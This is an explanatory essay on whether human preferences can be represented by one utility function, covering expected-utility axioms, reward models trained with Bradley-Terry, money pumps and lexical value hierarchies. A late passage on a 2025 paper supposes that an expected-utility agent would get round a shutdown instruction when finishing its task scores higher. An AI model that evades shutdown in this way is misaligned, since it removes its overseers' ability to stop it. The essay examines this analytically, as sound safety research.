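# Can Human Preferences Be Represented by a Single Utility Function? The Case Against One-Dimensional Reward

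## Preferences, utility functions and reward models

A utility function assigns one number to each option a person might face, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, and decision theorists use them to work out which choices are rational when outcomes are uncertain. Since about 2017, machine-learning researchers have used a similar function, the reward model, to train AI systems on human judgements. Critics doubt that human preferences fit this form. They argue that people rank some values strictly above others, that values lie along several dimensions, that people differ from one another, and that people often do not know what they want until someone asks.

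### From a ranking to numbers

A preference relation specifies, for each pair of options, which one a person prefers or that the person is indifferent. Economists who favour "revealed preference theory" take a preference to be only a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that one option is more desirable, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. This disagreement affects how to interpret preference data. If preferences are choices, a click on answer A is a preference for A, but if they are judgements, the click is only evidence of one, and poor evidence if the person just skimmed the answers.

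Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 1. An ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options, so any numbers in the same order work equally well. This makes averages of ordinal utilities meaningless. For example, a coin toss between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while a toss between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but gives the second toss the higher average.

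In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences between utilities also matter. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring them with lotteries. The traveller can be offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, with the odds varied until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally be 1, 4 and 5. In general, if u is one such function, every other has the form a·u + b, with a positive. This method works only if the person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of utility theory.

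Utility in this sense is a numerical representation of preferences, though economists once largely thought of it as a quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility was defined from it. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers could both score the three cities 0, 0.75 and 1, even if the cities range from terrible to wonderful for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

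### Reward and value in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it is built to maximise the total. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers. The value of a situation is an estimate of all the reward still to come from it. A chess program rewarded only for winning receives nothing for sacrificing its queen, but the resulting position has a high value if it leads to a win.

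Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this usage conflicts with the one in discussions of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. There, a "value" is a moral or ethical principle, and both senses appear in the same papers.

Reward and utility functions also serve different purposes. A utility function describes preferences that somebody already has, whereas a reward function gives a target to an agent that otherwise has none. A designer can write down the target for chess, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good letter of condolence, so researchers try to learn the reward function from people. A description of human preferences then becomes the machine's target, and errors in the description carry over into the machine's behavior.

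### Training a reward model from pairs of answers

A reward model is a program that learns from human judgements to score outputs. Each training example usually consists of a prompt, two answers written by a language model, and a person's verdict on which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard reason for using comparisons: people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text, but they can reliably pick the better of two. Some developers have asked raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on an eight-point scale, and then, as Lambert notes, reduced each rating to A or B before training.

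To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number per answer. They adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

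A score is not a choice, so the training needs a bridge between them. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge picks one option over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it approaches 1 as r(A) − r(B) grows. Suppose raters compare A with B 100 times and choose A 75 times. The odds are three to one, so exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 3, and the difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit, and so do 101.1 and 100, because the probability depends only on the difference.

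Training reaches this gap by minimising a penalty on the model's predictions. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With 75 choices for A and 25 for B, the average penalty is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a gap of 1.1. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.80, because the model then gives A a probability of 95% and receives a large penalty for each of the 25 choices for B.

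The formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If B beats a third answer, C, 75% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2.2, so A should beat C 90% of the time. If raters choose A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores can fit all the data.

Differences between these scores matter, as they do for cardinal utilities, but a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently raters choose one answer over another, whereas choices between lotteries show how much is at stake for a person. A rater who nearly always picks the answer with the neater layout produces a wide gap while hardly caring about the layout. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a case where this goes wrong. An evaluator always values answers of one type at 1. The same evaluator values answers of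 another type at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. The evaluator prefers the first type in most comparisons, although the second is worth more on average even by the evaluator's own flawed valuations (4 against 1).

### Three claims in one

The 75% in the example could come from one person who picks A three times out of four, or from a crowd in which three quarters always pick A and the rest always pick B. The formula gives a gap of 1.1 in both cases. When annotators disagree, the reward model is "performing an act of aggregation", as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) puts it. It pools many people's judgements, whether or not its builders thought about how to pool them.

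*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) accordingly finds two assumptions in the standard method: that a single reward determines human preference, and that a single reward function can represent different people. There is a further assumption, that the preferences were there to be found. So "people have a utility function" can mean any of these:

- **One scale per person.** A single number for each option captures everything in one person's preferences.
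- **One function for everybody.** Whatever describes one person's preferences, be it a single number or a list of them, describes other people's as well.
- **A function that exists beforehand.** People's answers report preferences they already had, and do not create them.

Each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose raters compare replies to a bereaved person, and some replies are more honest while others are kinder. In the first case, each rater trades honesty against kindness at a steady rate, but the rates differ between raters, and each rater settled on one only while reading the first pair, influenced by the wording of the instructions. Each person then has a single scale, but it is not shared and did not exist beforehand. In the second case, all the raters respond alike, but they have no rate of exchange between honesty and kindness and would have ranked the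 replies differently under other instructions. One function then serves everyone, but it gives each reply two numbers and did not exist beforehand. In the third case, the raters arrive with firm convictions formed years ago, but these differ from person to person and offer no way to weigh honesty against kindness, so only the claim about prior existence is true.

Evidence against one claim may therefore not count against the others. A finding that two groups of raters disagree does not show that any individual rater lacks a single scale for their preferences. Training a separate reward model for each person would address the disagreement, but it would not help with a person whose values cannot be represented by a single number.

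It is sometimes hard to tell which claim fails, especially when a person cannot say which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies such gaps in preference by how they can close. A person may not have reflected yet, and if reflection would lead to exactly one answer, the preference already existed. If several answers would complete the ranking equally well and nothing yet settles which, the utility function did not exist beforehand. Other gaps may never close because the person cannot compare the considerations on a common scale, and in these cases the claim that fails is that a single scale exists. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

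In 2023 Casper and colleagues, themselves AI researchers, raised two of these worries when they called fitting a reward model to human values "a doubly-misspecified problem", meaning that the model has the wrong form in two ways. They argued first that an individual's values are hard to represent with a reward function because they are intricate, depend on context and change over time, and second that a single function cannot represent a diverse society. They classed both problems as fundamental, so a full solution would require something other than RLHF. To support the second claim, they cited three earlier projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. These rates do not separate real differences of opinion from lapses of attention, so on their own they do not show how much of the disagreement a better model should preserve.

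### How common the assumption is

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far alignment research relies on this picture. They began with four much-cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After discarding those that mention "value alignment" only in passing, they kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions. By their count, 87% of the papers use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for values. They also found that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% do not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

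The way they chose the papers raises the first two figures. Utility maximisation is built into RLHF, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, so a sample of papers that cite the founding work on RLHF will contain a lot of it. The sample is better evidence about that line of research than about alignment as a whole.

Annotators also found some of the questions hard to answer consistently. They agreed 84.2% of the time on whether a paper uses utility maximisation, but only 54.0% of the time on whether it treats value as one thing or many (monism against pluralism), the question closest to whether each person's preferences fit on one scale. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.365 for utility maximisation and 0.218 for monism. The study reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen questions in its table average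 about 70%. It acknowledges that the questions are difficult to reduce to two or three possible answers, and does not claim to be an objective survey.

There is also a dispute about what the 87% means. Smart and colleagues hold that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to a set of beliefs about human values, including that they are individual, static and of a single kind. That seems too strong, since a researcher can use a formula without believing it. Lambert teaches the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that often works well, but his book also says that modelling preferences at best reduces many dimensions to one number. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), one of the four founding papers, states that its procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the team's own labellers and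 researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

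## When preferences can be written as one utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which patterns of preference can be represented by a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. Their theorem is the main reason economists and AI researchers feel justified in describing a person's wants with one number per outcome.

### The four axioms

Without uncertainty, a person's preferences over a finite list of options can be written as a utility function if the person can rank every pair and the rankings never form a cycle. The function numbers the options from worst to best. These numbers are only ordinal, so they show which option is preferred but not by how much, and cardinal numbers require preferences among lotteries.

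Write A ≽ B for "the person likes A at least as much as B", and A ~ B for "the person is indifferent between A and B". Write pA + (1−p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise B. The letters can stand for outcomes or for lotteries. The axioms are:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. This fails if the person cannot compare the two at all.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
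- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. This fails for anyone who ranks one value strictly above another and accepts no risk to it.
- **Independence.** For any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. If two lotteries share a part, that part makes no difference to which is better.

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving one number to each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

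EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The proof also assumes that people judge a nested lottery only by the overall probabilities of its final outcomes, so a coin toss for a ticket to a second coin toss counts the same as a single one-in-four chance of winning the prize. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a technical assumption.

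### Building the function for one person

The traveller's utilities were 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, because Bangkok for certain was as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. One can find this probability by narrowing the range step by step. If the traveller turns down a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam but accepts a 90% chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Continuity guarantees that the traveller is indifferent at some probability in between.

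So far the number only restates one answer, but the other axioms let it predict choices that nobody has offered yet. Suppose the traveller must choose between these two lotteries:

- L gives a 50% chance of Bangkok and a 50% chance of Amsterdam.
- M gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam.

The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff, so by independence we can replace Bangkok with that gamble in L. L then becomes a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and a 62.5% chance of Amsterdam. The traveller prefers Cardiff, and M gives a higher chance of it, so the traveller should choose M. Comparing expected utilities gives the same answer more quickly, since L has 0.375 and M has 0.4. If the traveller chooses L, their preferences violate at least one axiom.

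The scale also covers options better than Cardiff or worse than Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller prefers Dubrovnik to Cardiff, and is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a coin toss between Dubrovnik and Amsterdam. Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, so half of Dubrovnik's utility must equal 1, and Dubrovnik gets 2. A week at home might be worse than Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Amsterdam for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of Cardiff and an 80% chance of staying at home, then home gets −0.25, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0.

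The unit and zero point of the scale are arbitrary because changing them never alters the ranking. Multiplying all the utilities by 4 and adding 1, for example, does the same to every expected utility, so the lotteries stay in the same order. Other changes do alter the ranking. Squaring the utilities keeps the cities in order, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at about 0.56 and Cardiff at 1, but the lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff still scores 0.75, which puts it above Bangkok even though the traveller is indifferent between them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it also makes no sense to call Dubrovnik twice as good as Cardiff, even though their utilities here are 2 and 1.

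### What the theorem leaves open

The traveller's 0.75 summarises a pattern of preferences. The theorem does not imply that a quantity called utility exists in the traveller's head. Schwarz compares utility with length. A pencil is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, but neither number is part of the pencil. Whether the brain also computes something like utility is a question for neuroscience.

The theorem also doesn't show that utilities cause choices. The utilities are derived from the preferences, so saying that the traveller took Bangkok over the coin toss "because its utility is 0.75" explains nothing. A traveller who followed habits or rules of thumb would have the same utility function if those habits or rules produced the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede this point about a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage,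 which derives both a person's beliefs and their utilities from their preferences. The *Notes* argue that expected utility is still the best explanation of preferences that fit it. That argument is reasonable for someone who deliberately weighs options, but weaker for someone who acts from habit.

It is also unclear how much these utilities mean outside lotteries. Suppose a person is indifferent between $400 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. If $0 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $400 has utility 0.5. The method gives this result whether the first $400 would do the person as much good as the next $600 or the person just dislikes gambling. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Savage warned against confusing such numbers with the older idea of utility without risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

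Finally, the theorem doesn't show that anybody obeys the axioms. The best-known evidence that people break one comes from the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
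| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 because it removes any risk of ending up with nothing. The same people often prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, since they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function can represent both preferences. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. The two pairs differ only in the last column. Within each pair, both lotteries pay the same amount in that column, so under independence that column should not affect the choice.

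Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ever Since Allais* that Savage broke one of his own axioms when Allais questioned him in 1952, then decided he had made a mistake and corrected his choices. They also cite a 2022 review of 81 experiments that describes the Allais paradox as "a fragile empirical finding". The paradox tends to appear when the probabilities are small or the prizes are large and hypothetical.

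### The money pump

Savage's change of mind suggests a different defence of the axioms, which is that people who break them have reason to correct themselves. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide that reason by showing that a person who breaks an axiom can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only a little salary. But C pays so much more than A that the academic prefers C to A. The dean charges $20 per swap, and the academic pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60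 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

An academic who knows the dean's plan can avoid paying $60 to end up back with A. They can foresee that if they agree to the second swap, they will hold B and pay for the third, which leaves them with A and $60 down. If they stop after the first swap, they keep C and are only $20 down. They prefer C to A, so they stop there, having paid for a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

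Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean now announces all the offers in advance:

1. The academic can pay $20 and leave with A.
2. An academic who refuses can leave with B, for free.
3. An academic who refuses again can choose between C and A, also for free.

The academic would take C at the third stage. Knowing this, they would treat the second stage as a choice between B and C, and take B. The first stage is then a choice between B and A minus $20. If the academic prefers A to B by more than $20, they pay the dean for a contract they already had.

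This argument still rests on Gustafsson's disputed assumption that the rational choice at each stage depends only on what can still happen. On this assumption, an earlier plan gives the academic no reason to choose A once they would rather have C. But an academic who planned at the start to refuse the first two offers and choose A at the end, and then did so, would keep A and the $20. Anyone who thinks it can be rational to stick to a plan can therefore reject the assumption and avoid the money pump.

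Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness and independence as well as transitivity, though the one for completeness is especially controversial. He finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. But even a perfect money pump would show only how people ought to arrange their preferences, not that they do so. A reader of Sotala's essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* asked why nobody was getting rich from other people's inconsistencies, and suggested that most people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. People can therefore have cyclic preferences for years without losing money on them.

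### How any behaviour can be made to fit

Some apparent cycles disappear when the outcomes are described more fully. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. But staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative was the mountains. If staying at home instead of going to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of going to the mountains, Maurice ranks four outcomes without a cycle.

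But this defence is always available. The academic might value a history in which three contracts change hands for $60 above every other history, in which case the academic got what they wanted. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever somebody does, there is a utility function that rates exactly that history highest. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, whose utility function could assign 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that fitting a utility function is no evidence of having goals. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the reasoning, all behavior maximises some utility function, but not all behavior is directed at a goal.

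Saying that a person has a utility function is therefore informative only if we restrict what counts as an outcome. The academic has no utility function over contracts and sums of money. If outcomes are whole histories, everyone has a utility function, but it predicts nothing because each history happens only once.

It is hard to say where the restriction should come from. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. On this rule, Maurice faces four outcomes if it is reasonable to care about cowardice, and his preferences form a cycle if it is not. The rule blocks the trivial answer, but the axioms are supposed to test whether preferences are rational, and applying them now requires first judging what a rational person may care about.

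A typical reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer itself, so it cannot fit a rater whose preferences form a cycle. For example, a rater might prefer a blunt answer to a rambling one, a tactful answer to the blunt one, and the rambling answer to the tactful one. The assumption that a single score can represent people's preferences is therefore a claim about people that evidence could refute. Whether step-by-step rewards can capture preferences over longer histories depends on further axioms.

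### A short description that predicts

Within a restricted domain, a utility function describes preferences very compactly. A list of preferences among 20 outcomes would need an entry for each of the 190 pairs. A utility function needs only 20 numbers, which also cover the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. This compactness is the practical argument for using a single function, and it doesn't require anyone to obey the axioms perfectly, as long as the predictions are good.

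In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against modelling people as maximizers of a utility function, but call the assumption "wildly successful" and the bedrock of modern economics. They also point out that machine-learning researchers rarely assume perfect choice. The usual model makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β·EU(c)), where EU(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at large β the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities in place of scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that random errors don't reproduce people's systematic mistakes, such as responding to how a question frames the options and misjudging very small probabilities.

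Sotala grants that a sufficiently complicated utility function could describe any person, but he finds models such as decision field theory more useful. In that model, attention moves between the possible consequences until one option gathers enough support, which can explain why people choose differently under time pressure. A commenter replied that simple economic models already predict behavior well, for instance that people buy less of a good when its price rises, and Sotala agreed that they can be useful in certain situations. The price example is weak evidence, though, because a shopper who split a fixed budget at random would also buy less, on average, of whatever had become more expensive. A good test needs many choices by the same person, in a setting where inconsistent choices could be detected.

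### Fifty choices per person

Dembo and colleagues ran such a test with 168 undergraduates in California. Each student made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts. Each account was tied to one of three equally likely events, and only the account whose event occurred would pay out. The prices of the accounts changed from one decision to the next. The computer picked one of the 50 decisions at random and paid the student for it, so students had a reason to take every decision seriously.

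Suppose a student has a budget of 80 to spend on tokens in three accounts. In one decision, tokens in the first account cost 2 and the others cost 1. The student buys 30, 10 and 10 tokens for 80, although 10, 30 and 10 would have cost only 60. In another decision, tokens in the second account cost 2 and the others cost 1. The student buys 10, 30 and 10 for 80, although 30, 10 and 10 would have cost only 60. The student chose each bundle when the other was cheaper, and no utility function that rises with the number of tokens fits both choices.

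The economist Sydney Afriat proved that such a function exists exactly when a person's choices contain no contradiction of this kind, whether directly between two bundles or through a longer cycle. Few people avoid such contradictions across 50 choices, so the researchers also used Afriat's consistency score, which measures how far every budget would have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. The student above would score 0.75, which means wasting up to a quarter of the money, while a score of 0.95 means wasting up to 5%.

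Dembo and colleagues tested each student against three increasingly strict standards. The loosest allows any utility function that rises with the number of tokens. The second also requires the function to respect stochastic dominance, which means a person never chooses a lottery if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. The student's first choice alone breaks this rule, because the cheaper bundle gave the same chances of 30, 10 and 10 tokens and left 20 to spend. A student with a lucky account could meet the first standard and fail the second. The strictest standard is expected utility.

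| Standard | Perfect fit | Score above 0.95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% | 0.968 |
| One that respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% | 0.898 |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% | 0.874 |

One interpretation is that most people come close to maximising a utility function. Almost two thirds of the students behaved as if they had a stable utility function and wasted less than 5% of their money. Afriat described such a person as one who "has a definite structure of wants" but pursues it imperfectly. A separate analysis of the same data, by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, found that expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in students' choices. More complex theories that drop independence captured 85.2%, so they were barely better by this measure.

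Dembo and colleagues emphasise that for 85.1% of the students (by coincidence the same figure), the shortfall from the first two standards together was larger than the further shortfall from adding independence. The design of the test does not explain this result. When the researchers simulated people who respected dominance but otherwise chose at random, only about 20% scored above 0.9 for expected utility. The students' choices were closer to expected utility than their failures on the other standards would suggest. This is uncomfortable for economists, who since Allais have mostly repaired the theory by weakening independence and keeping the rest.

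Failures of ordering were common but usually small, so they don't show that people's preferences are mostly cyclical. The median score falls by about 0.03 for failing to fit any utility function, by another 0.07 once dominance is required, and by about 0.02 for expected utility. These differences between medians are only a rough guide, but they suggest that violations of dominance account for most of the loss.

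The students' contradictions also differed in form from the academic's. Every student whose choices contained a cycle had at least one direct reversal, choosing one bundle over a second and elsewhere the second over the first. Theories in which people have definite but cyclic preferences cannot explain these reversals. Dembo and colleagues suggest that a student's preferences may shift with the budget on offer, or that students consider only some of the bundles they could afford. They doubt that the students just occasionally chose at random, because scores based on half of a student's decisions closely matched scores based on all of them. If they are right, the Bradley-Terry model, which treats inconsistency as random noise, leaves out part of how people choose.

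The experiment made it easier for a single function to fit, because every account paid in the same tokens and no student had to weigh money against anything else. A person can pass this test and still have no rate at which they would trade honesty for kindness, or refuse to put a price on either.

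## Hierarchies of values: strict priorities, and means to ends

A hierarchy of values can mean that some values take strict priority over others, so that no amount of comfort, for instance, makes up for the loss of a life. It can also mean that people want some things for the sake of others, as they want medicine for the sake of health. Strict priorities conflict with a single utility function when choices involve risk. A single function can accommodate wanting one thing as a means to another, although a list of utilities alone omits the connection between them.

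### A ranking with no utility function

Philosophers call a strict priority "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when two words share the first. For example, a rater judging replies to a bereaved person might give honesty lexical priority over kindness. If we write (h, k) for a reply with honesty h and kindness k, the rater prefers the reply with the higher h and considers k only when both replies have exactly the same h.

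In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that if h and k can be any real numbers, no utility function represents this ranking. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives the proof in a few steps:

1. Suppose there is such a function, u. At each honesty level a, the rater prefers (a, 2) to (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). The numbers between them form an interval, and each honesty level has one.
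2. If b is greater than a, the rater prefers (b, 1) to (a, 2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, so each honesty level has at least one fraction to itself.
4. All the fractions fit into a single endless list, but the real numbers do not. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

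Debreu's proof needs a continuum of honesty levels. A lexical ranking of finitely many options has an ordinal utility function, like any other complete ranking without cycles, and so does one whose options can be put in an infinite list. Dean's construction adds the options one at a time and gives each a number that fits its rank, which is always possible because there is another number between any two. For example, if raters score honesty (h) and kindness (k) in whole numbers from 1 to 10, u = 10h + k works. The kindest reply at honesty 1 gets 20, which is still below the 21 for the least kind reply at honesty 2. Any real set of ratings is finite, so Debreu's proof is no obstacle to training a reward model on one.

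The real obstacle is the rater's attitude to risk. Suppose reply A is at (2, 2), reply B at (2, 1) and reply C at (1, 10), and the rater prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But a rater who accepts no risk to honesty prefers B to every lottery in which the chance of A is below 1. When the chance is 1, the lottery is simply A, which the rater prefers to B. No lottery is exactly as good as B, so no expected utility function can represent the rater's preferences over lotteries, even with only these three replies. The formula 10h + k ranks the replies correctly, at 22, 21 and 20, but wrongly predicts that the rater would choose the lottery over B whenever the chance of A is above 0.5.

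### Utilities in ranks

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of the theory without continuity. Each outcome gets a vector, a list of numbers in order of importance. A person prefers the lottery with the higher expected value for the first number, and later numbers count only if the expected values of all earlier ones tie. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler derivation, which sorts the person's differences in preference into classes that form the levels of the hierarchy.

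The rater assigns B for certain the vector (2, 1), with expected honesty first and expected kindness second. A lottery with a 99.9% chance of A and a 0.1% chance of C has (1.999, 2.008). The rater prefers B because it has more expected honesty, even though the lottery has more expected kindness. A coin toss between A and C has (1.5, 6), and one between B and C has (1.5, 5.5). These tie on honesty, so the rater prefers the first, which has more expected kindness. Such a rater satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and violates only continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson found no full money pump. It is therefore hard to show that someone with strict priorities is making a mistake.

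The difficulty with strict priorities is that the lesser values hardly ever matter. Two real courses of action seldom carry exactly the same risk to the highest value, and the slightest difference settles the choice. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on an online forum, uses a similar point to reinterpret ordinary utility functions as covering only preferences comparable in strength to the strongest ones at stake. "Indifference" then means that a person does not care enough to give up any chance of something more important. On this reading, one number per reply would predict most of the rater's choices, failing only where a lesser value breaks a tie.

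A designer can also imitate a strict priority with a large weight. Suppose an AI assistant scores 1,000 points for keeping a safety rule and between 0 and 10 points for being helpful. No single answer can be helpful enough to make up for breaking the rule, so the score ranks answers exactly as a strict priority would. But if helpfulness adds up over a long job, 101 answers that each gain 10 points outweigh one breach. And if an answer only risks a breach, a gain of 10 points outweighs any risk below 1%. Raising the weight to a million moves these limits to 100,001 answers and a risk of 1 in 100,000, but every finite weight has some limit.

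In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose giving an instruction to shut down lexical priority over an agent's task, with no limit on that priority. An agent that maximises expected utility will get round such an instruction whenever finishing its task scores higher. They suggest that a developer's instructions could take the same priority over a user's. The agent then faces the same problem as the rater. If it applies the priority to probabilities, it will give up any amount of useful work for the smallest reduction in the chance of disobeying.

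Ordinary comparison data cannot show whether raters hold a strict priority or just give one value a heavy weight. If they choose the more honest reply every time, no finite score gap fits best under the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 7 gives each choice a probability of 99.9%, a gap of 14 gives 99.9999%, and a wider gap always fits slightly better. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask about small risks to honesty, or offer very large amounts of kindness in exchange for a little honesty.

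### Thirst before bread

The best-known defender of hierarchy in economics was Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. His *Choice, Expectations and Measurability* (1954) used lexical orderings to attack the assumption that preferences are continuous. Mayumi's thesis on this work repeats two of the examples: bread cannot save someone dying of thirst, and life in a palace is no substitute for food. Georgescu-Roegen added that people can satisfy each want, and that they feel the next one only after doing so.

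This addition allows lesser wants to affect choices. Once people have drunk enough, more water is worth nothing to them, so they choose based on food. *Hierarchy of Needs and the Measurement of Poverty and Standards of Living* (Deutsch and Silber, 2024) quotes a later passage in which Georgescu-Roegen concluded that the least important want within reach determines the choice. If two jobs both pay enough for water, food and shelter, but only one also pays enough for a guitar, someone who wants a guitar will choose that job.

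The philosopher James Griffin distinguished two claims about such cases. One value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. There is "discontinuity" if enough of one value is better than any amount of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that both are compatible with measuring the two values on a cardinal scale. Suppose the utility of a units of health and b concerts is a + b/(b + 1). One concert is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9 and 99 are worth 0.99, but no number of concerts is worth as much as one unit of health. A single utility function can therefore represent discontinuity, as long as the value of the lesser good has an upper limit.

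Much of the evidence for a hierarchy of needs is also compatible with an ordinary utility function. Deutsch and Silber study the order in which households in 35 countries acquire durable goods, reasoning that a common order reveals a hierarchy. They also report an older finding that a 10% rise in the price of a broad category of spending, such as food or travel, cuts purchases by no more than about 5%. The economist Marc Lavoie's explanation was that goods that meet different needs cannot replace each other.

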